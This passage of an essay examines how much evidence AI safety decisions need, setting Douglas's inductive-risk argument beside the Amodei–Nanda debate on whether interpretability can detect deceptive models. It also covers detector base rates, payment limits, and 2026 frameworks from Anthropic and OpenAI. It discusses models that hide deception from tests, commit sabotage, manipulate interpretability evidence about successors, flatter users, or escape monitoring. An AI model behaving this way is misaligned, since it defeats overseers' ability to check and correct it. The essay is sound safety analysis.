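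Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argues that scientists take inductive risks long before they report a result. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of female rats given dioxin. Pathologists re-examined the rats' liver slides in 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree, so they took a majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless makes dioxin look safer, which favours laxer regulation, while one who calls them all cancerous may impose needless costs on industry.

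The study also had about 50 rats in each group, too few to detect a 1% increase in cancer. A dose with no visible effect may therefore still cause cancer, and an apparent safe threshold may only be the limit of what the study could detect.

Researchers who look inside models face similar choices, such as how active a feature related to concealment must be before they report it. By the time a result reaches the person deciding whether to release the model, the researchers have already chosen a balance between missed dangers and false alarms, possibly without knowing what was at stake.

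Inductive risk is a good reason to demand more confidence when more is at stake. However, it applies to scientists and safety engineers alike, and the confidence doesn't have to come from a more complete explanation. For example, Rudner's drug inspector can measure the amount of poison in a drug without knowing how the poison kills.

### Amodei and Nanda on looking inside

Amodei argues that much of our confidence that a model is not deceptive has to come from examining its internals. Behavioural tests are unreliable here because a deceptive model can hide its deception. The opacity of models also makes it hard to prove that a danger is real. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that nobody had caught a model having power-hungry thoughts in a truly real-world setting, which left people with theoretical arguments that some found compelling and others laughable.

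Amodei's long-term goal is a kind of brain scan for AI models that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it alongside other methods, as doctors use MRI scans to diagnose a disease and follow its treatment. He would bet strongly on reaching this goal within five to ten years, but he worried that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

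About ten days later, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejected a view he had once held, that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He first wrote the post against the stronger claim that interpretability is the only reliable route, then added a correction because Amodei does not explicitly make that claim.

Nanda accepts that a model would probably find it harder to fake its thoughts than its words. But he thinks people who reject behavioural tests for this reason are making an "isolated demand for rigor", since interpretability has equally deep problems. Its tools leave errors nobody can explain, and models store many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. Researchers who find no deception circuit can't be sure they didn't miss one. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to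 be sure.

He concludes that neither approach is likely to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He isn't very confident in this forecast, partly because he can't predict what large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might discover.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. A tool that detects most problems would be a huge advance, but it would not by itself support a claim that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Suppose 5% of similar models have one, and a check flags 90% of those and 10% of harmless models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the check passes five of them along with 855 harmless ones. A model that passes therefore still has a 5/860 chance of being dangerous, or 0.58%, which is much lower than 5% but almost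 six times the 0.1% threshold.

Nanda proposes combining imperfect methods that fail in different ways. If the developer adds a second check that is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently, a model that passes both has a 0.065% chance of being dangerous, which is below the threshold. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 0.58%. Interpretability can therefore be valuable even if it is no better than behavioural testing, as long as it misses different dangerous models. But these calculations require detection rates, which researchers can measure only on problems they already know about, such as the ones they plant in audits.

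Some replies to Nanda's post defend a larger role for interpretability. One commenter pointed out that if a safe model and a dangerous one gave the same results on every behavioral test, telling them apart would require internal evidence. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the internal evidence would be good enough. Another noted that companies put great effort into making a model's answers sound friendly, so its internals may be less misleading than its answers. This is a reason to give internal evidence more weight as long as nobody trains models to look good on it.

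A third commenter thought it would be enough to find out whether deception is common and rising or rare and falling, without ruling it out. On this view, the direction of change matters most because a model that is close to aligned will help to align its successor. Even partial interpretability could detect such a trend. But a falling trend gives little assurance if one deceptive act could be catastrophic, and the commenter acknowledged that the argument rests on further assumptions.

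### The cost of demanding a complete explanation

A developer who insisted on a complete explanation might never get one. According to AI Frontiers, a terabyte-sized model probably cannot be compressed into something a person can grasp, and if it could, a vastly simpler model might have done the same job.

Such a developer might also ignore useful warnings. Suppose only one model in 2,000 (0.05%) has the dangerous mechanism, so the developer would normally release the model. If the check with the 90% detection rate then raises an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to about 0.45%. That is above the threshold, so the developer should now hold the model back and investigate. More than 99% of such alarms would be false, and the evidence would be too weak to publish as a scientific discovery. Yet it is strong enough to justify a delay, because the stakes are so high that even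 a small chance of danger matters. The early safety data on flecainide were also incomplete, but they helped to prompt the trial that uncovered the deaths.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, so it aims its research at "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model inserts a security flaw into monitoring code, for example, the team would want to know whether the model was scheming or just confused. To answer that, the team would need evidence about that incident but would not have to show that the model never schemes.

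Even so, a presence claim can need strong evidence. A suspicion may justify a week's delay, but the team points out that a developer who wants others to take serious action will need a rigorous case. Such a case is hardest to make when a model misbehaves rarely and hides it well.

### Less detail about the network, more assurance about the remainder

Safety decisions may need a different kind of explanation than science does, rather than a higher score on the single scale of completeness used so far. Such an explanation could leave out almost everything about how a model writes sonnets or translates Finnish, as long as there was good reason to believe that nothing left out could cause the harm in question. A thorough account of one circuit may be excellent science without giving that assurance.

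Assurance can come from limiting what a model can do, even if part of its computation remains unexplained. Suppose a model can make payments only through a separate program, which refuses any payment above £100 and stops after ten payments a day. The model can't lose more than £1,000 a day through payments, whatever its weights compute. Somebody has to check that the program works and that the model can't alter it or find another way to pay, but this is much easier than explaining the model. Such limits become harder to rely on as models become more capable and people give them more to do.

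A proof that bounds the effect of the undescribed parts would provide similar assurance from inside the network. Gross and colleagues have proved such bounds for small networks, but nobody has a useful one for a large language model. Bengio and colleagues report that current methods can't provide strong quantitative assurances about how the most advanced systems behave. ARC's estimates of rare events would be a compromise, giving a probability instead of a guarantee, if ARC could get them to work on trained models. Assuming that the undescribed parts are random would not be enough, because a mechanism that training had shaped to evade detection would likely be among them.

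A commenter on Nanda's post proposed discarding the unexplained part of a model. If people understood 99.9% of the model, they could build a reduced model from what they understood and run that instead. A deception circuit in the missing 0.1% would then never run. The reduced model might be good enough to do research, or to supervise the original while people worked on explaining more of it. Nobody would have to prove that the original had no deception circuit, because nobody would have to trust it.

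Another commenter objected that explanations so far cover only tiny parts of models and account for perhaps 20% to 50% of those parts. Performance also dropped when OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from features, and a reconstruction is still far from an explanation.

Another reply concerned the meaning of "understood". A feature labelled "Paris" might carry extra information in the exact strength of its activation that the label doesn't mention, and anyone who copied the feature into the reduced model would copy that information too. Thousands of rules that each make sense might also combine into something nobody expected. The proposal therefore works only if the explanation states everything its parts can do, which is a much stricter requirement than describing what they usually do.

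This different standard seems better than a uniformly higher one. It explains why toxicologists could safely leave most of the biology of limonene's tumours unknown, and why the account of neurons 2 and 4 can be excellent without including any information about the other 11 neurons' mistakes. But it isn't easier to meet. For large models, most of the available assurance about the unexplained part comes from restrictions and monitoring outside the network, while interpretability mainly provides warnings and supporting evidence.

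### What researchers and developers asked for in 2026

A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptably low. It can combine tests, restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the model's internal workings. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio and colleagues say that the assessment behind a safety case has to cover the system's whole life and all of its safeguards, including how they interact.

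Bengio and colleagues also write that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that a model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. For example, they write that OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect excessive flattery in an April 2025 version of GPT-4o. But they do not expect interpretability to solve this problem soon. Some developers already use it to supplement their alignment tests, but Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether new mechanistic methods work better than simple ones. They consider finding out the main goal of safety research in this area.

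Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the company's own plans. It recommends that developers of AI systems with access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge make a strong argument that these systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. At first the argument may rest mainly on what the systems are unable to do, which is like showing that a necessary part is missing. Later it will probably also need restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the models have no propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. The claim that this propensity is absent would be only one part of the argument.

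For systems that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic plans alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", but it does not specify how much of a model researchers must explain. For the same systems, it recommends "very high evidentiary standards" to the industry, including a careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Such manipulation is also a serious concern for interpretability, because AI systems increasingly help to carry it out. If a deceptive model labelled the features of its successor, a report that found no problems would be very weak evidence that the successor was safe.

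OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats the abilities elicited from a model in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule that out, much as the EPA presumes that a chemical is dangerous at low doses. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

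OpenAI makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence together, so no single method has to be conclusive. But its highest tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that monitoring it and its written reasoning can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. Evidence from the model's internals would matter most in that case, when it would also be hardest to trust.

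OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, shows a developer asking for more evidence as the stakes rose. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and was holding back its largest planned training run until smaller runs had provided more evidence of alignment. It was worried about risks during training and internal testing, before any release. Interpretability could contribute only indirectly to the decision about the largest run, because that model had no weights to examine yet.
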